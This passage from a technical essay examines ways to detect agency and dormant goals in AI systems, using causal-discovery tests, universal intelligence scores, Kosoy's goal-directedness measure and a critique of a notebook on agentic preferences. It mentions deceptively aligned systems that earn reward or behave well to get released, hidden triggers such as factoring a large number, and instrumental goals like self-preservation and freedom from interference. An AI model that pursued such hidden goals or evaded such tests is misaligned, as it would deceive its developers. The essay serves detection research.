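where $\mathrm{Pa}_V$ stands for the variables that directly affect $V$, and $\varepsilon_V$ for chance influences from outside the model. An experimenter intervenes on a variable by replacing its equation, for example with a constant.

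Kenton and colleagues add a second layer. Object-level variables describe what happens on one occasion, such as which way a mouse turns. Each has a mechanism variable, written with a tilde, that determines how it depends on its causes. For a decision $D$, the mechanism $\tilde D$ is the policy. ("Mechanism" here has nothing to do with a network's internal computation.)

Causal models usually assume that mechanisms don't affect one another. The law that relates air temperature to altitude, for instance, is the same in a flat country and a mountainous one. Policies break this assumption. A firm's pricing rule, for example, depends on how its customers respond to prices. An arrow from another mechanism into $\tilde D$ may therefore be evidence of an agent.

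Whether an agent changes its policy also depends on the timing of the intervention. *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, a 2023 paper, distinguishes pre-policy interventions, which agents can take into account when they choose their policies, from post-policy ones, which come too late for that. In Kenton and colleagues' models, changing a mechanism is pre-policy and setting an object-level variable is post-policy. If a mouse plays the same game every day and learns only from previous days, moving the cheese permanently is a pre-policy intervention, and moving it for one day without warning is post-policy.

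### A mouse on ice

In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability $p=0.75$ and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability $q=0.9$. Going right therefore succeeds if the mouse keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

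$$P(\text{cheese}\mid\text{right})=pq+(1-p)(1-q)=0.675+0.025=0.7$$

Going left succeeds in the remaining cases, with probability 0.3. The difference between the two probabilities is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, or 0.4. If $q$ falls to 0.1, the difference becomes −0.4, and a mouse that knows about the change should go left. If $q$ falls only to 0.6, the difference is 0.1 and going right is still better. An experimenter who tried no larger change would see no change in the mouse's behaviour and might conclude that it was indifferent to the cheese.

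Kenton and colleagues' first algorithm tests for an arrow between two variables by changing one and checking whether the other changes, with all other variables held fixed. Even this small example has three object-level variables and three mechanisms, so the algorithm must check 30 ordered pairs, each under various settings of the other four variables. They note that more efficient procedures exist. The algorithm finds that the mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese.

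The mouse wants the cheese for its own sake, though, and cares where it ends up only as a way to get the cheese. To distinguish the goal from the means, the algorithm cuts some of the links between variables and repeats the experiment.

| What changes | Link cut beforehand | Does the policy change? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese: $q$ from 0.9 to 0.1 | none | yes |
| Ice: $p$ from 0.75 to 0.25 | none | yes |
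| Ice: $p$ from 0.75 to 0.25 | from position to cheese | no |
| Cheese: $q$ from 0.9 to 0.1 | from choice to position | no |

If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse has no reason to care about the ice. It has no reason to respond to anything if its choice no longer affects its position. An arrow into a policy is called terminal if the policy still responds after the supposed goal's downstream effects are cut, but stops responding when the decision has no effects. Here only the arrow from the cheese's mechanism is terminal.

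The second algorithm uses these arrows to label the variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points into its mechanism, and a utility if one leaves its mechanism. Variables joined by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. A third algorithm works in the opposite direction, starting from a diagram with known decisions and utilities and deriving which mechanisms each policy should respond to.

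The procedure can reveal influence that a diagram of a single occasion does not show. Earlier researchers had proposed training a content recommender on the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would have no incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers would probably fit such a model to past clicks. If users' opinions had shifted differently in response to recommendations, the predicted clicks and the recommender's policy would have been different too. By their test, the recommender may still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

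### Where the procedure gives the wrong answer

Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms recover the correct diagram under five assumptions. They assume that agents choose the best policy in every situation and never switch between equally good policies without a reason. They also assume that only decisions have terminal arrows into their mechanisms, that the experimenter can impose any deterministic relation between a variable and its causes, and that each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to exactly one agent.

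They consider the last assumption the most restrictive and give two examples that break it. In one, a human and a robot share a utility, and the procedure treats them as a single agent. In the other, agent A's decision affects agent B's utility but not A's own, which depends on what B does. A can still benefit from its choice of policy because B responds to that policy, but the algorithm labels A's decision as chance. A model that behaved well so that developers would release it could be in a similar position if the developers judged its policy as a whole, since its good behaviour would serve its goal only through their response. The assumption that agents always choose the best policy also seems doubtful for trained networks, which might fail to adapt because they lack the skill.

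Results also depend on which variables the observer includes, and Abel and colleagues use this point to argue that agency is relative to a frame. Kenton and colleagues give an example with three variables: a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself and whether its readings are correct. When the model includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is a utility. If the observer leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the observer leaves out correctness instead, the thermometer becomes the utility. On the lever grid, an observer who left out the lever could find that the system's position was the utility, and so mistake a lever-seeker for a corner-seeker.

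The level of detail in which a system is described can matter as much. Actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning, have an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor is trained to get high predictions and the critic to make accurate ones, so neither directly pursues reward. If an experimenter changes what the actions lead to but holds the critic fixed, the actor doesn't respond. Yet the actor and critic together adapt to get more reward. Kenton and colleagues suggested a simpler diagram with one reward-seeking agent but didn't justify it. Jørgensen and colleagues later did so by showing that the simpler diagram is a valid abstraction of the detailed one. A developer who tested each component separately could therefore miss a goal that only the whole system has.

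### The thermostat and the frozen policy

Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat will keep switching the heater on whenever the room is too cold. It doesn't change its policy, so on this definition it is not an agent. But designers who had known about the alteration would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

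For most systems trained by reinforcement learning, Kenton and colleagues conclude that the policy alone is generally not an agent, but the policy together with its training process is. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the policy is frozen once training ends. They regard this conclusion as an insight because much of a simple agent's goal-directedness comes from the process that made it. Under Jørgensen and colleagues' version, a "non-trivial" agent must behave differently in at least two contexts even when its immediate inputs are the same. A frozen policy never does, so it doesn't qualify under this version either.

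This is a serious gap for anyone looking for dormant goals. On the lever grid, the developers penalised every move. If they had penalised staying still instead, training would have produced a policy that moved, so the training process responds to the penalty. It can't respond to what a lever does, because no training grid had one. The procedure would find an agent that pursues the developers' reward if applied to the policy and its training together, and no agent if applied to the frozen policy, but neither result would involve the lever.

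The gap in the toy example also appears in CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a few training levels, the networks learned to pursue something different. By this test, that suggests the coin is the goal of the networks and their training taken together. But the networks trained without such levels generally ignored the coin.

### Finding a new route without retraining

The seeking policy is also frozen, but it gets around walls it has not encountered before. Whether this counts as adapting depends on how the observer draws the diagram. If the diagram includes the picture of the grid as an object-level variable, the policy is a fixed rule that maps pictures to moves, and new walls only change its input. If the diagram omits the picture and treats the walls as part of the mechanism that turns moves into positions, new walls change the effects of the moves, and the moves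 change in response.

MacDermott and colleagues object to this arbitrariness. They consider a mouse that observes where the cheese is and goes towards it. An observer can draw essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, but Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only when the model includes them. MacDermott and colleagues' maximum entropy score is the same either way, and it measures degrees of goal-directedness, whereas the procedure gives only a yes or no.

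The diagram without the picture at least separates the three policies. On an open grid, the seeking policy outputs "up" four times when the lever is in the top left corner and "right" four times when it is in the bottom right corner. The idle and reflex policies each do the same thing in both cases.

We still need to test whether the seeking policy responds to the lever because of what its moves achieve. If walls seal off the lever so that no move can reach it, the policy stays put wherever the lever is, as an agent would. But if an engineer disconnects the controls and nothing in the picture shows it, the policy keeps outputting "up" for one lever location and "right" for the other, although neither move has any effect. Because the policy still responds to the lever, the arrow isn't terminal and the procedure doesn't label the policy's moves as decisions.

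That verdict seems too harsh, because a person holding an unplugged game controller would also press different buttons for different levers until they noticed the problem. Kenton and colleagues assume in their experiments that the system is aware of each change, and a frozen policy can respond only to what its input shows. A fairer test would show the disconnection in the policy's input, but the seeking policy's training gives no basis for predicting what it would do then.

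*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) provides a way to describe such tests, by letting each agent respond only to the interventions it can see. A tester could disconnect the lever twice, once with notice to the system and once without. If the system went to the lever only when it had no notice, that would be good evidence that it went there to reach a working lever. If it went both times, it might be following a habit, or it might want to stand on the lever whether or not the lever worked.

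### Language models that adapt during a conversation

If a user explains that a command now does something different, a language model can change how it uses the command, even though its weights don't usually change while people use it. Has its policy changed, or is it also a frozen policy, as the unchanged weights might suggest?

Orseau and colleagues use "policy" to mean a rule covering every possible history. In that sense, the model hasn't changed its policy, because the explanation is part of the history and the rule already specified how to respond to it. By that standard, a person's policy never changes either. Kenton and colleagues need a narrower rule, one that covers a single episode and can change between episodes. If the whole conversation is one episode, the model's policy stays fixed. If each task is a separate episode, the model adapts from one to the next without any change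 to its weights, and can count as an agent.

Ryan Carey raised a related difficulty in a comment on zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), which announced the paper. To apply the definition to a physical system, an observer has to know what counts as a policy, and Carey doubted that questions such as whether a spinal reflex is a policy have objectively right answers. Carey thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than how to do it.

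Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, agreed that the method relies on dividing variables into two layers, but replied that repetition provides a natural way to do this. If a system repeatedly chooses between options and receives a reward, its policy in the second round depends on what it chose and received in the first. If the observer removes the first round's choice and reward from the diagram, an arrow remains from the mechanism that produced the reward to the second round's policy. Merging the two rounds then gives the layered diagram. Everitt also replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers. He suggested calling systems that are agentic in themselves "proper agents", and thought humans qualified but ants probably didn't quite.

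Repetition answers part of Carey's objection, because an observer who knows what the rounds are can use it to work out how to draw the diagram. But it doesn't determine where one round of a conversation ends and the next begins.

In their later post on agency, MacDermott, Everitt and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree. They use Dennett's classification, which sorts agents by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. For example, a species may adapt to cold by growing thicker fur over many generations, while a person who notices the cold puts on a coat. MacDermott and colleagues place language models at the highest level because these models learn a great deal from people in training and can learn more from a prompt. They also propose measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs afterwards, and which changes to its environment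 or goal it can handle.

A test of whether an agent adapts has to run long enough for the agent to learn that the effects of its actions have changed. Suppose that a language model plays the mouse's game many times in one conversation and considers only two values of $q$, 0.9 and 0.1. Earlier rounds have made it 20 to 1 confident that $q$ is 0.9, and then $q$ drops to 0.1 without notice. Each result now shifts the odds by a factor of 7/3, in the right direction 70% of the time. Even an ideal learner needs four more results favoring 0.1 than favoring 0.9 before it should consider 0.1 more likely, which takes ten rounds on average. A test that stopped after five rounds would miss the adaptation about three times in four. Telling the model about the change would be quicker, but would also test whether it believed what it was told.

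Even when a system clearly adapts its policy, the adaptation doesn't show where its goal came from. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) defines agency as behaviour driven by the system's own objective. If a language model deceives someone to achieve an objective that an experimenter put in its prompt, the prompt and the model's training are enough to explain the deception. None of the paper's experimental designs could show that the objective was the model's own, and its authors know of no existing experiment that does.

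That standard may be stricter than a developer needs. The seeking policy's goal also came from training, and the policy would go to the lever whether or not the goal was its own in some deeper sense. In practice, the source of a goal matters because changing the prompt may remove a goal that came from the prompt, but is less likely to remove one that came from training. A tester could look for this difference by changing what the lever does under many prompts, including some that give the model no goal.

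## Can agency be averaged over all possible environments?

A tester who changes what the lever does still has to choose which changes to try. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoid that choice by including every environment that a computer program can describe. They wanted a definition of machine intelligence that did not rest on any one culture or species. After surveying psychologists' definitions, they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments" and expressed this as a weighted sum over these environments.

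There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, and measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program $p$ that outputs $x$ on a chosen general-purpose computer $T$, known as the reference machine:

$$K(x)=\min_p\{\ell(p): T(p)=x\}$$

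A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A trillion coin tosses almost never have a description much shorter than the full list. The complexity of an environment $\mu$ is that of a program that computes how it responds. Each extra bit halves its weight, so the universal intelligence of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^{\pi}$$

where $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward $\pi$ can expect in $\mu$, which may not exceed 1. The top score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent with its history, weights each one in this way, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly. The score is still a common reference point, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it to place general intelligence and superintelligence on one continuous scale, with AIXI at the far end.

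### Whose goal does the score measure?

The reward in this formula comes from the environment. Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into the agent instead, but decided against it because each agent would then have only one goal. A mesa-optimiser has a built-in goal of this kind.

In their example, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well, because Deep Blue can only play chess. The score is a sensible measure of general ability, but it would be a strange measure of goal-directedness, since "it is trying to win" explains Deep Blue's moves very well.

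The score is even less useful for comparing the three policies on the lever grid, which all ignore reward. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) extends the framework to environments that can punish as well as reward, and shows that certain symmetries in the complexity measure make the intelligence score symmetric too. Suppose every environment has an equally complex counterpart in which all the rewards change sign. A policy that ignores rewards acts the same way in both, so its rewards cancel out. The idle, reflex and seeking policies would therefore all score zero, as would any system that pursued its own goal without regard to reward, however skilfully. A deceptively aligned system, however, could score very high, because it earns reward as a means to its own ends.

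### The effect of averaging on a dormant goal

A tester could repair this by replacing the reward with the suspected goal and counting only how often a policy reaches a lever. The weights then cause a different problem. Suppose that describing a grid with a lever takes 20 bits more than describing one without. The grid with the lever then has a weight $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, times smaller. If these are the only two grids, the seeking policy averages about 0.00000095 and the idle policy zero. In the earlier mix, where one grid in a hundred had a lever, the gap was 0.01. A tester who drew grids at random according to these weights would need about 3.1 million draws for a 95% chance of drawing at least one with a lever.

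Twenty bits is a modest assumption. One of the cues that Hubinger and colleagues suggested for a deceptive system was the factors of a famous 2048-bit number. A program containing such a number may need about 2,000 extra bits, which would give that world a relative weight of around $10^{-600}$. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticises the universal score on similar grounds, because an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

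Legg and Hutter deliberately give less weight to environments that punish sensible reasoning. They describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" The player gets the note for answering "Yes" and loses it for answering "No". By the thirteenth round, any sensible player answers "Yes", and the questioner then shoots them. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might answer "No" and survive. Legg and Hutter don't want a test of intelligence to favour that player, so they choose weights under which following the simplest pattern succeeds on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data.

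The discount is defensible in a measure of competence, but a developer looking for dormant goals is worried about the thirteenth round. A tester could instead choose the weights by hand, as *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) does when it replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks. If lever grids had half the weight, the seeking policy would average 0.5. But a tester who knew to put the lever on the list would already have found the situation that matters.

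### Taking the maximum instead

Scoring each policy by the environment in which it does best would count rare worlds that averaging may hide, but it would also give the idle policy a high score. Every world would count in full, however many bits it took to describe, including both the lever world and one that rewards the idle policy for staying put.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, meaning that no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If a rival did beat a policy in this sense, the two would have to act differently after some history. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" that reproduces this history, then gives the full reward forever if the system takes the original policy's next action, and nothing forever if it does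 not. The rival does worse there, which contradicts the assumption. These environments need only finitely many states, so excluding complicated worlds would not remove them all.

Fixing the goal in advance as reaching the lever helps a little, because it excludes worlds that reward standing still. But the reflex policy reaches the lever when the walls are in column 2, so its maximum is 1, the same as the seeking policy's. Even the idle policy gets 1 in a world where a conveyor belt carries anything that stands still to the lever. A maximum over environments would detect every dormant goal, but it would also falsely flag almost every other policy.

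### Charging for the explanation

The maximum fails because it lets a tester tailor a world to the policy at no cost. Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, proposes a measure that charges for the tailoring. Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, wants a theory that can recognise agents without assuming their goals, and lists mesa-optimisers among its uses. One version of the measure looks for a utility function that is simple to describe but that few policies serve as well as the observed one:

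$$g'(\pi)=\sup_{U,M}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{\Pr_{\pi'\sim\xi}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi'}[U]\ge \mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi}[U]\big)}-K(U,M)\right]$$

Here $U$ is a utility function, and $M$ is a reference machine that defines a weighted mixture of environments, $\zeta_M$. The distribution $\xi$ draws a policy $\pi'$ at random, with short programs more likely than long ones. The first term is large when a random policy seldom does as well as $\pi$ in that mixture. The second term subtracts the number of bits needed to describe the utility function and the mixture together, and the supremum is over all pairs of the two.

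A small example uses the lever grid, with $M$ fixed and made-up program lengths. Suppose the goal is "reach the lever if there is one, and otherwise don't move", which takes 25 bits to describe. Suppose also that a random draw produces a policy of $\ell$ bits with probability $2^{-\ell}$, and that no program shorter than a policy's own does as well as that policy.

| Policy | Program length | Score for the lever goal | Score for a goal that restates the policy |
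|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 5 bits | 5 − 25 = −20 | about 0 |
| Reflex | 30 bits | 30 − 25 = 5 | about 0 |
| Seeking | 50 bits | 50 − 25 = 25 | about 0 |

Each policy keeps its better score, so the results are 0, 5 and 25. A goal that just restates the policy doesn't raise the score, because describing it takes about as many bits as describing the policy. If eight other programs of 53 bits also did as well as the seeking policy, they would double the chance of drawing a program that good, and the policy's score would fall to 24. Kosoy slightly prefers another version, $g$, which counts only the length of the shortest program that does as well, and would leave the score at 25. It is an open problem whether the two versions always agree to within a constant.

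This measure avoids the dilution that averaging causes. It depends only on whether another policy does at least as well, not on the size of the seeking policy's advantage, so an advantage in a lever world with a weight of one in a million is enough. The 20 bits needed to describe a lever are part of the goal's description length, which is subtracted from the score once, rather than dividing the score by a million. But the calculation uses the whole policy, including its responses to pictures with a lever, which behaviour in training does not reveal.

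Program length is also a poor measure of how much computation a policy performs. A program that simulates every possible plan and picks the best can be little longer than the description of its goal. It would then score low, even though it is a standard example of an agent. Kosoy expects to replace Kolmogorov complexity with a measure suited to limited computing resources. One established measure, due to Leonid Levin, accounts for running time by adding the logarithm of the number of steps to the program's length. Under this measure, trying all 390,625 sequences of eight moves would add at least 18.6 bits.

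### Which programming language?

All these scores depend on the reference machine. A program written for one machine can run on another through a translator, so changing machines alters any Kolmogorov complexity by at most the length of a translator. Legg and Hutter find this somewhat reassuring because the weights change only by a bounded factor. But a 20-bit translator allows the weights to change by a factor of about a million, which could restore the weight the lever world lost or reduce its weight by the same factor again.

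Leike and Hutter show that the ranking of policies can change completely. They put extra weight on a specially built environment while still giving every computable environment some weight. On the grid, 99.9% of the weight could go to a world that shows a lever and gives the full reward forever if the system's first action is to stay, but nothing forever if it moves. The idle policy then scores above 0.999, and the seeking policy below 0.001. Reversing the rule reverses the scores. They also prove that any computable policy, even "do nothing", can get arbitrarily close to the maximum score under some choice of machine, and that AIXI can get close to the minimum. They conclude that the universal score is "entirely subjective".

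Legg and Hutter had anticipated some dependence on the reference machine, and suggested allowing only simple ones. They expected the choice among these to matter little for highly capable agents. A related idea is to require short translators to and from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter object that this moves the problem to the choice of standard. Their construction also suggests that the requirement would be too weak. It can produce a machine on which doing nothing is the only optimal policy, as long as its expected reward is more than 0.1% of the maximum. This machine needs a translator of only about 10 bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translator in the other direction has to describe the favoured policy, but "do nothing" takes very few bits to describe.

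Markus Müller tried to find natural machines based on how easily machines simulate one another, but failed because the distribution he was looking for does not exist. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) concludes from Leike and Hutter's results that if some class of machines is especially suitable for learning from data, that class can't allow arbitrary weights.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, make two further replies. The first is that a very powerful agent would do well on any reference machine if it could train on sample environments before the test, but this doesn't help with a system whose policy is already fixed. In the second, they suggest a reference machine that resembles the real world, so that each challenge would be weighted by how likely it is to arise. That would make the average more relevant to a developer, but a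 rare trigger would still have little weight.

Kosoy responds by changing the measure. A machine that punishes any departure from a policy has to contain a description of that policy, which the term $K(U,M)$ penalizes. As a result, changing the machine used to measure complexity changes $g$ by no more than a constant. This is an improvement, but the constant can be larger than the differences that matter. In the small case, the reflex policy and the seeking policy differ by 20 bits, and a translator between two ordinary programming languages could easily be longer. The bound is useful only for policies with much higher scores.

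### What can be computed

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly. A search may find a short program for an environment, but no general method can show that there isn't a shorter one, because some programs run forever and no procedure identifies all of them. Researchers have therefore computed substitutes. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) proposes restricting the environments to games and using a weighting that also accounts for running time.

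Legg and Veness sampled environments by writing random programs in BF, a language with eight instructions, plus one they added to produce random symbols. Short programs come up more often, so this sampling already weights the environments. Twenty bits is only about six symbols in this language, so a lever would need a very short description to be even that likely. They stopped any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in one cycle of interaction, and about 90% finished in time. An agent's score is its average reward over the sample. The test also reverses the sign of the rewards in half of the programs so that an agent acting at random scores zero. The seeking policy would also score zero, for the reason given earlier.

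The newest substitute uses a language model as the reference machine. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) measures the complexity of a description by how improbable its words are under the model, and adds the logarithm of the number of tokens the model needs to carry it out, following Levin. In the test, systems continue sequences, such as a list of Mediterranean countries in clockwise order. Across twelve language models, this complexity had a correlation of −0.79 with performance. The complexity estimates came from a model with 14 billion parameters, so a fairly small model can estimate the difficulty of questions that stronger models fail.

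The exam tests whether a system can find a pattern, not whether it pursues a goal. But its way of counting bits gives an idea of how easily an average over situations described in ordinary language would miss a trigger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token takes about 17 bits to encode if the model assigns every token the same probability. Including one such token in the description of a situation reduces that situation's weight in the average by a factor of 100,000.

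## Can a goal be agentic whatever world it is pursued in?

Some researchers want to score goals instead of policies. SPAR listed a spring 2026 project, "Define Agentic Preferences", that aimed to find a mathematical definition of how agentic a reward function is. Joar Skalse of Deducto Limited mentored the project, and he is almost certainly the "Joar" whose questions *Joar questions* answers. The notebook holds that the score should not depend on the environment. Whether any useful score can meet that requirement depends partly on when two reward functions count as the same goal.

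### When two reward functions express the same goal

In one question, the mentor notes that different reward functions can express the same preferences, and suggests that a definition of agency should score them equally. Otherwise the score would depend on how someone wrote the goal down.

Let $R(s,a,s')$ be the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$. The value $J(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$ is its expected total reward, discounted by a factor of $\gamma$ per step. Two reward functions order policies the same way if one policy has a higher value than another under the first function exactly when it does under the second.

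Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the order of preferences. If the lever gives a reward of 10 and each move subtracts 1, changing these to 20 and 2 leaves every preference the same.

Potential shaping is less obvious. Someone assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state. The reward for every move from a state $s$ to a state $s'$ then goes up by

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

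Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.9 and that one cell of a grid has a potential of 5, while the others have 0. Entering the cell adds 4.5 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 5. If the system leaves one step after entering, discounting reduces the 5 to 4.5, so the visit gains nothing. If it stays forever, it loses 0.5 at every step, and these losses also total 4.5 after discounting. In general, the extra terms cancel except for $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which no policy can change.

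Engineers use potential shaping to give a learning system hints about how close it is to its goal. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that in finite-length episodes, every final state must have a potential of zero. If the episode ended as soon as the system entered the special cell, the system would keep the 4.5.

A further change, called S′-redistribution, preserves preferences only for a particular transition function $\tau$. It moves reward between the possible results of an action but keeps the average the same:

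$$\sum_x \tau(x\mid s,a)\,\big[R_2(s,a,x)-R_1(s,a,x)\big]=0$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the old and new reward functions, and $\tau(x\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $x$.

For example, suppose a system on an icy floor chooses once between staying put and stepping right. If it steps, it lands on the right with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the left. Landing on the right is worth 1 under goal A, slipping to the left is worth 3 under goal B, and staying put is worth 0.6 under both.

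| Floor | Stepping right, goal A | Stepping right, goal B | Staying put, either goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Dry (no slipping) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

On ice the two goals agree about everything. On a dry floor, A favours stepping and B favours staying.

Skalse and Abate proved that, for a given environment and discount factor, two reward functions order all policies identically if and only if some combination of scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution turns one into the other. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) builds on this theorem.

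The mentor's list requires a definition to be unaffected by redistribution only if the definition is relative to an environment. According to the notebook, agency is independent of the environment and the notebook's definition is unaffected by redistribution. No informative score can have both properties. In a world where every action leads to place X, the rewards for arriving anywhere else make no difference, so redistribution can change them to anything. In a world where every action leads to place Y, redistribution can likewise change the rewards for arriving at X. Together, these two steps can turn any reward function into any other. A score that is independent of the environment and unaffected by redistribution in every environment must therefore be the same for all goals.

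Scaling and potential shaping are safe to ignore because they preserve preferences in every environment, but other changes do too. Suppose that the only rewards are for opening one particular door, which leads to either a blue room or a green room. One goal gives a reward of 2 for blue and 1 for green, and another gives 1 for blue and 2 for green. The policy can't influence which room lies behind the door, so under both goals it is best to open it as early and as often as possible, whatever the odds of each room. Neither scaling nor shaping turns one goal into the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that such pairs exist and criticise EPIC, an earlier way of comparing reward functions, because it can treat them as different. So a definition that passes the notebook's two checks for all environments could still give different scores to goals that always rank policies the same way.

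### An ideal agent built from curiosity and control

Kapelko sets out the notebook's definition in full, starting from active inference. According to this theory, a living thing survives by staying within a narrow range of conditions, so it tries to avoid surprise, which is large when something happens that it considered improbable. It can do this by correcting its model of the world or by acting to make the world match the model. Kapelko links curiosity to the first and empowerment to the second:

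$$L_{C}=-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x),\qquad L_{E}=\max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;S_{t+n})$$

Here $p$ is the actual probability of each event and $q$ the probability that the system predicted. Empowerment, an idea that Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005, is the largest amount of information that a sequence of $n$ actions $A^n$ can carry about the state $S_{t+n}$ that follows. It is high when a system has many options and each has a predictable result. The ideal agent then minimises

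$$A=\alpha L_C+\beta L_E+\delta L_M$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\delta$ are weights and $L_M$ stands for any smaller optimiser inside the system. The notebook breaks $L_M$ down into curiosity, empowerment and a further nested term, and so on.

The main evidence for this formula is that it seems to cover instrumental goals, which are useful for achieving many different final goals.

| Instrumental goal | Kapelko's explanation |
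|---|---|
| Freedom from interference | empowerment |
| Acquiring resources | empowerment |
| Recursive self-improvement | curiosity or empowerment alone |
| Perfecting technology | curiosity or empowerment alone |
| Preventing counterfeit utility | curiosity or empowerment alone |
| Self-preservation | curiosity and empowerment together |

Kapelko found no instrumental goal outside the two categories but acknowledges that nobody has a precise list of instrumental goals. The categories are also broad enough that it is easy to fit goals into them. For instance, it isn't obvious how either curiosity or the wish for more options would lead a system to prevent counterfeit utility, which means protecting itself from false signals of success.

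The signs in the formula conflict with the text, which describes empowerment as something an agent maximises, while $A$ is a loss, which an agent minimises. Suppose both weights are positive and the system is shut in a cell where nothing changes. It predicts everything correctly and controls nothing, so curiosity and empowerment are both zero and the loss from these two terms is as low as it can be. A system that followed the formula as written would therefore seek out the cell.

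Making $\beta$ negative corrects this for empowerment, but curiosity is harder to fix because Kapelko describes it in two ways. In the abstract, an agent minimises prediction error, while in the main text, curiosity rewards prediction error and sends the agent towards situations it predicts badly. If $\alpha$ were also negative, the agent could watch a fair coin forever. Each toss would score one bit even if the agent correctly expected heads half of the time, because the formula is the cross-entropy of $p$ and $q$. Kapelko calls it the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which would be zero for that coin.

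The nested term raises a different problem. Kapelko calls a mesa-optimiser a function that is close to the ideal agentic one. But Kapelko also says that when a system's behaviour doesn't affect curiosity or empowerment, the system is pursuing a mesa-optimiser's goals and isn't acting as an agent. By that second description, a system that went to a lever without gaining new options or learning anything would not be acting as an agent, though a developer would have as much reason to worry about the trip as before.

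### Empowerment depends on the walls

Mutual information can be written as a difference between two entropies:

$$I(A^n;S_{t+n})=H(S_{t+n})-H(S_{t+n}\mid A^n)$$

In a deterministic world, the actions determine which state follows, so the second entropy is zero. The first has a maximum of $\log_2 k$, reached when all $k$ reachable states are equally likely. Empowerment is therefore 0 bits in a closed cell and 3 bits where the system can reach eight states.

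On the lever grid without walls, a system at (1,1) can reach all 25 cells within eight steps, so its empowerment over eight steps is $\log_2 25$, or 4.64 bits. With the walls in column 2, it can reach only 12 cells in that time, and its empowerment falls to 3.58 bits. Disconnecting the controls reduces its empowerment to zero. Swapping the effects of "left" and "right" would make the seeking policy fail, but it doesn't change the system's empowerment, because the system can still reach the same cells.

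Unreliable actions also reduce empowerment. A system that can reliably move to either of two squares has 1 bit of empowerment, but if it slips to the wrong square a quarter of the time, it has only 0.19 bits.

*Joar questions* calls agency completely independent of the environment, but a few answers later it says that empowerment "completely depends on the environment's transition function". The second statement appears in the notebook's check of redistribution, which succeeds only because neither curiosity nor empowerment refers to the rewards that redistribution changes. The check therefore can't show whether a reward function's score stays the same when someone rewrites that function, which is what the mentor had asked.

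Empowerment is also a poor guide to the particular goal a developer is worried about. On an open grid, a system can reach six cells in two steps from the corner, an empowerment of 2.58 bits, and 13 cells from the centre, an empowerment of 3.70 bits. An agent that valued only empowerment over two steps would leave the corner and settle in the centre, unlike the seeking policy.

### Measuring the distance to the ideal

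Kapelko scores other goals by how far they are from the ideal one. *Metric of agency*, a set of working notes behind the paper, begins with a simpler rule that counts any function as agentic if it has curiosity or empowerment as a component. It then rejects the rule because the rest of the function could be anything, including a multiplication of that component by zero.

The replacement is a distance of the kind that Skalse and colleagues call STARC, short for "standardised reward comparison". It first converts each reward function into a standard form that ignores potential shaping and redistribution. For any fixed policy $\pi$, with $V^\pi(s)$ the reward it can expect from state $s$ onwards, one such form is

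$$c(s,a)=\sum_x \tau(x\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,x)+\gamma V^\pi(x)\big]-V^\pi(s)$$

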